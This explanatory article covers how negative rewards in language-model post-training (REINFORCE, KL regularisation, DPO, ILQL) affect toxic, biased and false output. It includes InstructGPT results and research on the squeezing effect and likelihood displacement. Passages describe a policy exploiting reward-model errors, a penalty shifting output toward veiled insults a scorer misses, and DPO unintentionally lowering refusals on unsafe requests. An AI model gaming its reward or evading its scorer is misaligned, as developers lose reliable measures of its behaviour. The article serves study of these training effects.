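# Penalising toxic, biased and false language model output: what negative rewards achieve and where they fail

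## What is a negative reward, and how is it given to a language model?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, from very large collections of web pages, books and other writing. That writing includes insults, stereotypes and errors, so a model fresh from pretraining, called the base model, produces them too. To address this, developers train the model further, in a stage called post-training. In one common form of post-training, people or programs score the model's output, and the training makes text with good scores more probable and text with bad scores less probable. A negative reward is a bad score, which developers use to discourage toxic, biased and false output, among other things.

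### One round: sample, score, adjust

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y. It does this one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This distribution over outputs is called the policy. The probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one output raises the total probability of the others.

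Reinforcement learning changes the policy in rounds. The model generates one or more outputs for a prompt. A scorer gives each output a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the average reward should rise. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, which Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, take as their starting point, the adjustment for one sampled output is

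R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction, and a reward of larger magnitude moves them further. Because one reward covers the whole text, a negative reward pushes down the probability of every token in a bad answer, including the harmless ones.

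In on-policy training, where the outputs come from the current policy, the sign of a reward does not alone determine its effect. Suppose the scorer gives −1 to every output. Each update pushes down the probability of the sampled output, and likely outputs are sampled more often, but the probabilities must still sum to 1, so the pushes cancel on average. Mathematically, the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own samples equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. For the same reason, adding any constant to all rewards leaves the expected update unchanged.

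Practical algorithms use this fact. They subtract a reference value, the baseline, from each reward, because doing so makes the updates less noisy. The baseline is often the average reward over several samples for the same prompt, and sometimes the estimate of a second trained network. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, and the advantage decides which way an output moves. Four batches of three samples show the effect:

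| Rewards | Baseline (mean) | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, −5, −10 | −5 | +5, 0, −5 |
| −5, −10, −10 | −8.3 | +3.3, −1.7, −1.7 |
| 10, 10, 4 | 8 | +2, +2, −4 |

The first batch changes nothing. In the third, training raises the probability of an output with a reward of −5 because the other outputs were worse. In the fourth, training lowers the probability of an output with a reward of +4. In what follows, "penalty" and "negative reward" therefore mean a reward low enough, relative to the baseline, that training lowers the output's probability. If a policy produces only bad outputs for some prompt, training makes the least bad one more likely.

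The cancellation fails when the outputs come from an older copy of the model, another model, or people. In this off-policy setting, a uniform −1 pushes the model away from the text in the dataset without limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on stored solutions to school mathematics problems, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and no baseline. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the generated solutions no longer contained an answer in the required format. When the same team reduced the push away from each wrong solution as the current model became less likely to produce it, training stayed stable and worked better than training on the correct solutions alone.

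### Where the scores come from

The quickest source of penalties is a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. It can score millions of outputs without human help, but its mistakes carry over into the reward.

Human preferences are slower to collect but cover a wider range of qualities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank four to nine outputs for the same prompt. They broke each ranking into pairs and used these to train a reward model, a network that scores outputs in place of a human judge. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(dispreferred)), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The team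 set it by shifting all scores until the labellers' own written answers averaged 0. A negative reward in that system therefore meant roughly that an output was worse than what a labeller would have written, not necessarily that it was harmful.

A rule-based judge applies written criteria, either as a simple program or as a language model that reads the rules along with the output. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) built a very simple one for a game in which a model asks questions about a hidden image. The model lost 2 points each time the other player's reply was exactly "yes" or "no". Replies such as "it appears so" drew no penalty under this rule, and a stricter version searched for a longer list of words and phrases.

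A fact checker compares an output with something known. This is easy in the mathematics training by Le Roux and colleagues, where a program only has to match the final number against a stored answer. For ordinary prose, the checker must identify each claim and find evidence for or against it, and an error at either step affects the reward.

Whatever the source, a penalty can reach the model in several forms. Reinforcement learning, as above, uses the number itself, usually together with a KL term, a cost for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and works straight from pairs. It raises

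log σ( β log [π(preferred) / μ(preferred)] − β log [π(dispreferred) / μ(dispreferred)] )

where μ is the starting model and β sets how strongly the comparison with μ counts. The part after the minus sign is the penalty: training gains by making the dispreferred output less likely than it was at the start. DPO asks only for a wider gap, and Le Roux and colleagues point out that its objective can improve while the preferred output also loses probability. Unlikelihood training is blunter. It adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's current probability, so the push weakens as the token becomes rare.

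### A toxicity reward of 0, −5 or −10

In a Reddit experiment, Snell and colleagues used GPT-2 small, a model that was tiny even by 2022 standards, to write replies to posts and comments. They ran 4 million comments through a toxicity filter that OpenAI offered to developers for blocking bad inputs and outputs. Comments rated non-toxic got a reward of 0, moderately toxic ones got −5, and toxic ones got −10.

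The method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), learns off-policy from the stored comments. One copy of GPT-2 learns to imitate all the comments, including the toxic ones. A separate network learns to estimate two values at each point in a text. V is the reward to expect given the words so far, and Q is the reward to expect if a particular token comes next. Q minus V is that token's advantage, so V serves as the baseline. When the system generates text, it multiplies each token's probability by e^(βA), where A is the token's advantage and β is a chosen multiplier, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In one sample comment complaining about a "horrible site", the token "censor" had an advantage of −0.9. With β set to 4, that cuts the token's probability to about 3% of its original value before rescaling.

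On 1,024 unseen prompts, the plain imitation model averaged −3.51, and a model that imitated only the non-toxic comments averaged −0.74. ILQL averaged 0.0 because the filter flagged none of its output. The same filter had set the rewards, so this perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, but a small study with 41 human raters ranked the models in the same order. The raters called 43 of 159 comments from the plain model toxic, 12 of 158 from the model with filtered data, and 4 of 164 from ILQL with the multiplier at 4. With the multiplier at 32, they called none of 164 toxic, but they found the comments from the lower setting more diverse in 282 of 289 comparisons.

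Snell and colleagues attribute the gap between filtering and penalising to the data. A model trained only on acceptable comments gets no information about what to avoid, and some of those comments are borderline cases that passed the filter. To test this explanation, they randomly reassigned the moderately toxic comments to one end of the scale or the other. The filtered model's average worsened to −1.61, while ILQL's stayed at 0.0. This is decent evidence that bad examples contain information that good examples don't. It is weaker evidence about penalties in general, because ILQL's advantages act only during generation and never change the weights of the model that imitates Reddit, whereas most training methods that developers use do change the model's weights.

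### Toxic, biased, untruthful

Ouyang and colleagues' instructions to their labellers define toxic text as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". Truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead, so an answer that goes along with a false premise fails even if each sentence is defensible. The instructions describe bias as the use of biased language against a group, which covers open slurs and stereotypes. Researchers who test models for bias usually define it more broadly, as a systematic difference in how a model treats groups.

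The differences matter because each reward applies to a single output. A reader can usually judge toxicity from a single text in its context, and most of the information needed is in the text itself. But context does matter. Ouyang and colleagues note that toxic text from a customer chatbot does harm, while the same text might help someone building a better toxicity detector.

Bias is often invisible in a single output. Winogender, a set of sentence pairs about occupations, includes the sentence, "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair." Neither this sentence nor the version with "she" deserves a penalty. Any bias lies in how much more probability the model gives to one version than the other, across mechanics, nurses and other occupations, so a scorer that reads one output at a time can't detect it. Snell and colleagues warn that their type of training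 is not ideal for constraining the whole distribution of outputs, and give fairness as an example.

A single text can contain a false claim, but a labeller can't detect it from the text alone. When Ouyang and colleagues asked their trained model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it politely answered that "some experts believe" the sock helps the brain out of its altered state. A toxicity classifier would not flag this answer. A labeller has to know, or look up, that there are no such experts, and one who doesn't know may well reward the answer for its confident tone.

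### InstructGPT: one training, three results

InstructGPT is long obsolete but still a useful early case, because Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured toxicity, bias and falsehood after the same training. They started with GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train the reward model. Finally, the team trained the model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, mixing in updates on the original pretraining text to keep it from losing other skills.

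When ranking outputs for training, the labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so a useful but offensive answer could rank above a polite but useless one. The reward therefore only partly penalised harm. For the final evaluation, the team reversed these priorities.

The table below shows the results of automatic tests on the 175-billion-parameter models. The middle column is for a model fine-tuned only on the contractors' answers. Toxicity is a classifier's average score on continuations of web text, many of them provocative, and lower is better. Bias is measured by entropy, where 1 means that the model gives both sentences of a pair equal probability, and 0 means that it gives one sentence all the probability.

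| Test | GPT-3 | Written answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, "respectful" instruction | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, "biased and offensive" instruction | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Entropy, Winogender | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| Entropy, CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |
| TruthfulQA, true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
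| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and human raters found the same pattern. When instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

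Bias did not improve. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's entropy even dropped (to 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs), which by this measure means more bias. The measure is crude, since a firmly anti-stereotypical model also gets a low entropy, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction simply made the model more certain, whether towards or away from stereotypes.

Truthfulness improved most. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers more than doubled in the automatic scoring. Ouyang and colleagues described the gain in human ratings as small but significant. In the preprint they wrote that such answers came "about twice as often", but in the peer-reviewed version they wrote only "more often". The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a slightly lower share of true answers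 than GPT-3 at that size. In a separate test, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the source text, the rate of invented material also fell, from 41% to 21%.

It is tempting to read the step from the middle column to the right-hand one as the effect of the rewards. That would be too quick, because the reinforcement learning started from a different, shorter run on the written answers, and because of the pretraining text in the mix. (Without that text, Winogender entropy was 0.618, so the return to GPT-3's level on bias may owe more to the pretraining data than to any reward.)

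Ouyang and colleagues didn't test why the three results differ, but judging by their data, part of the reason may be how often labellers could see each problem. Invented facts were common enough that labellers regularly saw them and ranked them down. Violent, sexual or denigrating outputs were so rare on the customers' prompts that the team found no statistically significant differences between models, so the rankings must have included few examples to penalise. A labeller comparing a handful of answers to one prompt also can't see a bias that appears only across many answers, such as how often the model makes a mechanic a man.

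## What distribution does a penalty aim at?

A reward applies to one output at a time, but training on rewards changes the whole policy. A penalty aims at the policy that would score best if training worked perfectly. Which policy that is depends on the KL term, which lowers a policy's score as it moves away from the starting model. A short formula gives the best policy when this term is included, but without it the best policy may be one that gives the same reply every time.

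In an invented example, a model responds to an ordinary prompt with an overt insult 10% of the time, a veiled insult 5%, a bland remark 60% and something informative 25%. A scorer gives −2 to overt insults and 0 to everything else, including veiled insults, which it doesn't detect. Each kind of reply counts as a single output to keep the arithmetic short.

### Reward without a KL term

The model's average reward is 0.1 × −2 = −0.2. The best possible average is 0, and any policy that never produces an overt insult achieves it. This includes a model that answers every question with "That's interesting" and one that produces only veiled insults. The reward does not favour the original mixture of replies over either of these.

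If one output scores even slightly higher than all the others, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on that output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to this problem, because the optimal model could produce only the single best text. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, describe the extreme case for toxicity as a model that produces one nonsensical but nontoxic sequence. Milder forms are common. Korbak, Perez and Buckley list earlier work on translation, summarising, story generation and dialogue in which training on rewards made text less fluent and less varied. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026)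 describe how models trained on answers that a program can check often get better at solving a problem on the first attempt but worse at solving it within many attempts.

Plain reward maximisation also disturbs outputs that have the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model in which every output has its own adjustable score. There the ratio between two outputs i and j changes at the rate

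d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

where p is an output's current probability and A its advantage. A common output gets more updates than a rare one, so it pulls ahead even when the two have equal advantages. In the insult example, the bland and the informative reply both start with an advantage of +0.2, but the bland one gets a push of 0.12 and the informative one only 0.05. If one follows the equation until overt insults are down to 0.2%, the bland reply has risen from 60% to about 90%, and the informative reply has dropped from 25% to about 9%.

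This collapse does not always happen, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable even among equally rewarded outputs. If all outputs have the same reward, every advantage is zero and their probabilities do not change. In the example, the drift continues only while the model still produces overt insults, and it slows as they become rare.

### The KL term and the best policy

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a prompt x, with π as the current policy and μ as the starting model,

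KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all outputs y and the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. KL-regularised reinforcement learning then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖μ)

With β = 0.5, collapse no longer improves on the untrained model in the insult example. A model that always gives the bland reply has a perfect average reward of 0, but its KL divergence is log(1/0.6) = 0.51, so the penalty is 0.26. Its total of −0.26 is worse than the untrained model's −0.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the KL term also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge. Further from that text, a high score may only mean that the policy has found an error in the reward model.

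The best policy under this objective has an exact form, and the derivation is short. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total, so the marginal gain must be the same for every output. Differentiating the objective with respect to π(y | x) gives r(y) − β log [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] − β, where r(y) is the reward. The last β is the same for all outputs, so at the optimum

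r(y) − β log [π\*(y | x) / μ(y | x)] = c

for some constant c. Solving for π\* gives μ(y | x) × e^(r(y)/β) × e^(−c/β). Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the last factor has to be 1/Z, with Z = Σ μ(y | x) e^(r(y)/β). Hence

**π\*(y | x) = μ(y | x) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z**

The new probability is the old one times exp(reward/β), divided by a normalising constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with Lagrange multipliers. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives both the formula and the uniqueness of the optimum without calculus, from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. The result is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman finds it in control theory from the 2000s, well before people who fine-tune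 language models largely rediscovered it.

Training usually includes the KL term in the reward, so each sampled output receives r(y) − β log [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)]. This lowers the reward for outputs that have become more likely since the start of training and raises it for those that have become less likely. At the optimum every output receives exactly c, so all advantages are zero and the average update is zero.

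DPO aims at the same formula with an implicit reward, provided that its assumptions about how people choose between outputs hold. ILQL's rule for generating Reddit comments also has this form, but its β multiplies the advantage, whereas the β here divides the reward, so a higher β shifts the distribution more in ILQL and less here.

### Overt and veiled insults

With β = 0.5, a reward of −2 multiplies the probability of an overt insult by e^(−4), or about 0.018. All other replies have a reward of 0, so their factor is 1. The table applies these factors to the ordinary prompt and to a hostile one, to which the starting model gives mostly abusive replies.

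| Prompt | Reply | Before | After multiplying | After dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Overt insult | 10% | 0.18% | 0.2% |
| | Veiled insult | 5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| | Bland | 60% | 60% | 66.5% |
| | Informative | 25% | 25% | 27.7% |
| Hostile | Overt insult | 80% | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| | Veiled insult | 15% | 15% | 69.9% |
| | Civil | 5% | 5% | 23.3% |

On the ordinary prompt, the penalty almost eliminates overt insults and makes each of the other replies about a tenth more likely, which is presumably what its designer wanted.

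The bland reply is 2.4 times as common as the informative one, both before and after training. Any two outputs with equal rewards keep their ratio in this way, because their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and divided by the same Z. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β therefore doesn't help a rare good output catch up with a common one that has the same reward. The rare output needs a higher reward. In the example, the informative reply's reward would have to exceed the bland one's by 0.5 × log 2.4, or about 0.44, for the two to become equally common. The same rule applies to bias. If a model makes the mechanic a man nine times out of ten, and neither version of the sentence is penalised, the formula preserves the nine-to-one ratio. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues note that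 a reward for single outputs can't express a goal such as "half of these texts should mention women".

On the hostile prompt, the veiled insult rises from 15% to 69.9% and becomes the most common reply, although nothing rewarded it. The penalty took most of the 80% probability held by overt insults, and the veiled insult and the civil reply gained it in proportion to what they already had, so the veiled insult is still three times as likely as the civil reply. Insults of both kinds together fall only from 95% to 76.7%, while a scorer that checks only for overt insults would show a drop from 80% to 6.8%. A heavier penalty would hardly change this, because even with no overt insults left, the split would be 75% veiled to 25% civil.

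Suppose the designer then extends the −2 penalty to veiled insults. Civil replies rise to 74.2% and veiled insults fall to 4.1%, but overt insults go back up to 21.7%, more than three times their share under the narrower penalty. The reward for overt insults hasn't changed, but they are more common because Z is smaller now that so little of the starting distribution is unpenalised. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on both its size and what else the starting model was likely to produce.

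All of this is only rescaling, so the formula is a useful baseline for real models. If veiled insults grow faster than civil replies, something other than rescaling must be contributing, such as a scorer that rewards veiled insults more.

### Why a finite penalty never reaches zero

The factor e^(r/β) is positive for any finite reward, so every output that the starting model could produce remains possible. The easiest way to see how much penalty a given target needs is through odds, the ratio of an output's probability to that of all other outputs. If only one kind of output earns a penalty, the formula becomes

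new odds = old odds × e^(r/β)

On the ordinary prompt, the old odds of an overt insult are 1 to 9. Reducing the probability to one in a million means multiplying those odds by about 0.000009, whose natural logarithm is −11.6. Multiplying that by β = 0.5 gives a reward of about −5.8. Each further tenfold reduction requires lowering the reward by another 1.15. A penalty a little less than three times the original therefore cuts the insults that remained under the original by a factor of about 2,000.

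The same −5.8 leaves 36 overt insults per million replies on the hostile prompt, where the odds before the penalty were 36 times as high. Reducing that to one per million requires a penalty of about 7.6. Even that may be too many. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deployed model may answer billions of queries. At one per million, each billion replies would still contain about a thousand overt insults.

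This leftover probability comes with protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents that protection as a guarantee: since the optimum gives every output some probability, the policy can't collapse onto a few. GX-Chen and colleagues show that variety can still collapse in practice. Because the reward is in an exponent, small differences in reward become huge differences in probability when β is small. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies one output's probability relative to another's by about 22,000, whereas at β = 0.5 it raises that ratio by only 2%. The other outputs remain possible at the lower setting, but they will almost never be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the loss of variety in practice comes from training that correctly pursues its objective. To prevent it, they add a reward bonus for good outputs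 that the starting model rarely produces.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believes before seeing the evidence. Multiplying the prior by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescaling, gives the posterior. Here the starting model is the prior, exp(reward/β) serves as the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior.

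The reading is literal when β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(reward) is that probability, and π\* is the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. For other rewards the "evidence" is more of an analogy, but any reward that is never positive can still be pictured as a censor who rejects some texts. In the insult example, the censor lets through 1.8% of overt insults and all other replies. Of 1,000 replies to the hostile prompt, 800 are overt insults, and the censor passes about 15 of them, together with the 150 veiled insults and the 50 civil replies. Veiled insults are then 150 of the remaining 215, or 70%. Sampling from the starting model and discarding what the censor rejects gives exactly the distribution that training aims at, without any training. An infinite penalty corresponds to a censor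 who rejects every overt insult.

For Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the main advantage of this view is that it separates choosing the target distribution from getting a model close to it. A model can fail at either step. The 69.9% of veiled insults is a failure in the choice of target, which better optimisation would only reproduce more faithfully.

They also make the bolder claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results, so the matching must be what works. This is a persuasive account of why the KL term is there. It is less useful in practice, and they admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choices such as the size of β and doesn't yet explain some regularities in how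 reward grows during training.

### From the formula to a trained model

For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, maximising the objective means minimising KL(π‖π\*). Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues prove that this also holds when the policy is a neural network with a fixed architecture. Such a network may be unable to represent π\* exactly, in which case the optimum is the closest distribution it can represent.

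The training also doesn't compute π\* directly, because there are too many possible outputs to list. It works from samples instead. Zhao and colleagues explain that this is a particular problem for rare outputs, because training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model happens to produce it. Once only one output in a million is an overt insult, one will appear about once every 2,000 batches of 500 samples.

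Zhao and colleagues tested this on DistilGPT2, a very small language model, with a toxicity classifier as the source of rewards. The model had to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability that the output contained any of a list of tokens, mostly swear words. Two standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly any further. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward outputs and then lowers the probability of those outputs in the first model. It reached a much lower probability of listed tokens, with almost the same average reward. The main runs had no KL term, so the probability that the formula leaves on low-reward outputs can't explain the stall. In tests on somewhat more realistic prompts, with models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, RePULSe also gave a better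 trade-off between average performance and very bad outputs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this carries over to large models.

Such a stall is hard to see in the average score. In the insult example, a policy with 1% overt insults on the ordinary prompt, five times the ideal share, scores only 0.004 below the optimum. A developer watching the training curve would probably think training was finished.

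*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same formula but notes that the common methods optimise approximations to the objective behind it. The KL term also has several versions, which differ in the direction of the divergence and in how the algorithm estimates it from samples. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out how to weight each version when the samples come from a different policy, so that the updates follow the intended objective. InstructGPT's training also mixed in updates on pretraining text, which the formula leaves out.

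When a real model's output differs from what its developers wanted, the cause may be the target or the training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates these causes for one measure of variety. Part of the gap comes from limited data, limited models and imperfect optimisation, and may shrink as these improve. The rest comes from the objective and can remain however much data there is.

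The formula also assumes that training can adjust each output's probability independently. In a neural network all outputs share the same parameters, so making one insult less likely also changes the probabilities of other texts. This can help if similar insults also become less likely. But the freed probability need not spread in proportion, as it does in the table. It may go mainly to whatever was already most likely, which is known as the squeezing effect.

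## What does training actually do to the other outputs?

The best policy under the KL term keeps the reference model's probability ratios between outputs with equal rewards. Training moves towards that policy in many small updates, and a single update doesn't preserve those ratios. It can lower the probability of good outputs that nobody penalised. A neural network's shared parameters complicate this effect, but it occurs even without them.

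### One update for one penalised token

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

πᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

The logarithm of token j's probability is therefore zⱼ − log Σₖ e^(zₖ). Its derivative is 1 − πⱼ with respect to the token's own logit, and −πᵢ with respect to any other logit zᵢ. A penalty moves the logits against this derivative, so with a penalty of 1 and a step size of η, one update changes them as follows:

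- penalised token j: −η(1 − πⱼ)
- every other token i: +ηπᵢ

The penalised token's logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so a likely token's logit rises more than an unlikely one's.

This example penalises the third of four tokens, which have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The step size is 1, far larger than in real training, to make the effect visible. The last column shows what would happen if the third token's probability fell by the same amount and the others kept their ratios to one another.

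| Token | Before | Change in logit | After one update | With ratios kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.705 | 0.639 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.261 | 0.319 |
| C (penalised) | 0.08 | −0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| D | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

Three logits rose, but only A gained probability. B and D lost some because their logits rose by less than A's, and the probabilities must sum to 1.

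For a small step, the log probability of an unpenalised token i changes by about η(πᵢ + πⱼ − S), where j is the penalised token and S is the sum of the squared probabilities. S is large when a few tokens hold most of the probability. An unpenalised token gains only if its probability is above S − πⱼ, which is 0.377 in the example. B is below this, so it loses probability even with a tiny step.

Penalising the most likely token, A, gives a very different result. The threshold is then below zero, and every other token gains probability. One update with a step of 1 gives probabilities of 0.440, 0.443, 0.095 and 0.022. Penalising a common token spreads probability out, while penalising a rare one tends to concentrate it. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement about negative rewards.

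### The squeezing effect

The term "squeezing effect" comes from Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that the penalised option loses probability and that the most likely of the other options gains. They also describe trends in which already unlikely options lose probability, and the squeeze is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the penalised option is rarer. The threshold above accounts for the last two trends, since S grows as the distribution becomes more peaked and πⱼ shrinks as the penalised token becomes rarer.

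To look for the effect in language models, the researchers used DPO to train small Pythia and Qwen models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of responses. At intervals, they measured the probability of many responses to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and dispreferred responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO, even the preferred responses.

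The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely next tokens. At each point in a preferred response, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the most likely next token, whether or not it was the one in the response. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. DPO rewards one response as well as penalising another, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. But in ordinary fine-tuning, which only rewards responses, the preferred responses kept gaining probability.

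Paraphrases of a dispreferred response lost probability more slowly than the response itself but faster than paraphrases of the preferred one, although none of the paraphrases appeared in training. Penalising one wording therefore also makes similar wordings somewhat less likely.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses first, so that the dispreferred ones were no longer rare when DPO began to penalise them. After four passes of DPO, this model's answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. This works because the dispreferred answer in ordinary preference data is often decent too. Applying the method to toxic text would mean first teaching the model to produce insults, which few developers would want to do.

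### Likelihood displacement

The fall in the probability of preferred responses is called likelihood displacement, a term from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). It can happen because DPO trains only for a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

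They tested a very simple case, in which a model reads a statement and answers with one token whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned the model briefly on the preferred answers, then trained it by DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
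|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" therefore made "Yes" much more likely. The change in the last row is harmless despite looking dramatic, because the answer still means yes.

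Their explanation is geometric. A model represents the text so far as a vector, and each token in the vocabulary also has a vector. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the text's. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred one's, which raises the logits of tokens whose vectors point in that direction. If the two tokens have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels most of what they share.

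An invented example with two dimensions shows how a push from "Never" towards "No" can make "Yes" more likely. The first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.2, −1), because "Never" is slightly more negative and much more emphatic. The inner product of this direction with "Yes" is +0.2, and with "No" it is −0.2, so the push away from "Never" is also a small push towards "Yes". Training also adjusts the vector for "No" itself, which makes "No" more likely, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

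The same thing can happen to refusals. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a compliant answer. The researchers always preferred a refusal to a compliant answer, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

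DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the response DPO trained against was usually a refusal. Developers who train an already cautious model on its own responses will get many such pairs unless they remove them.

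The geometry also suggests how to find the harmful pairs in advance. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the dispreferred response. A high score means that the two are similar from the model's point of view. On a general preference dataset, groups of pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred responses, in exactly the predicted order. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, predicted little.

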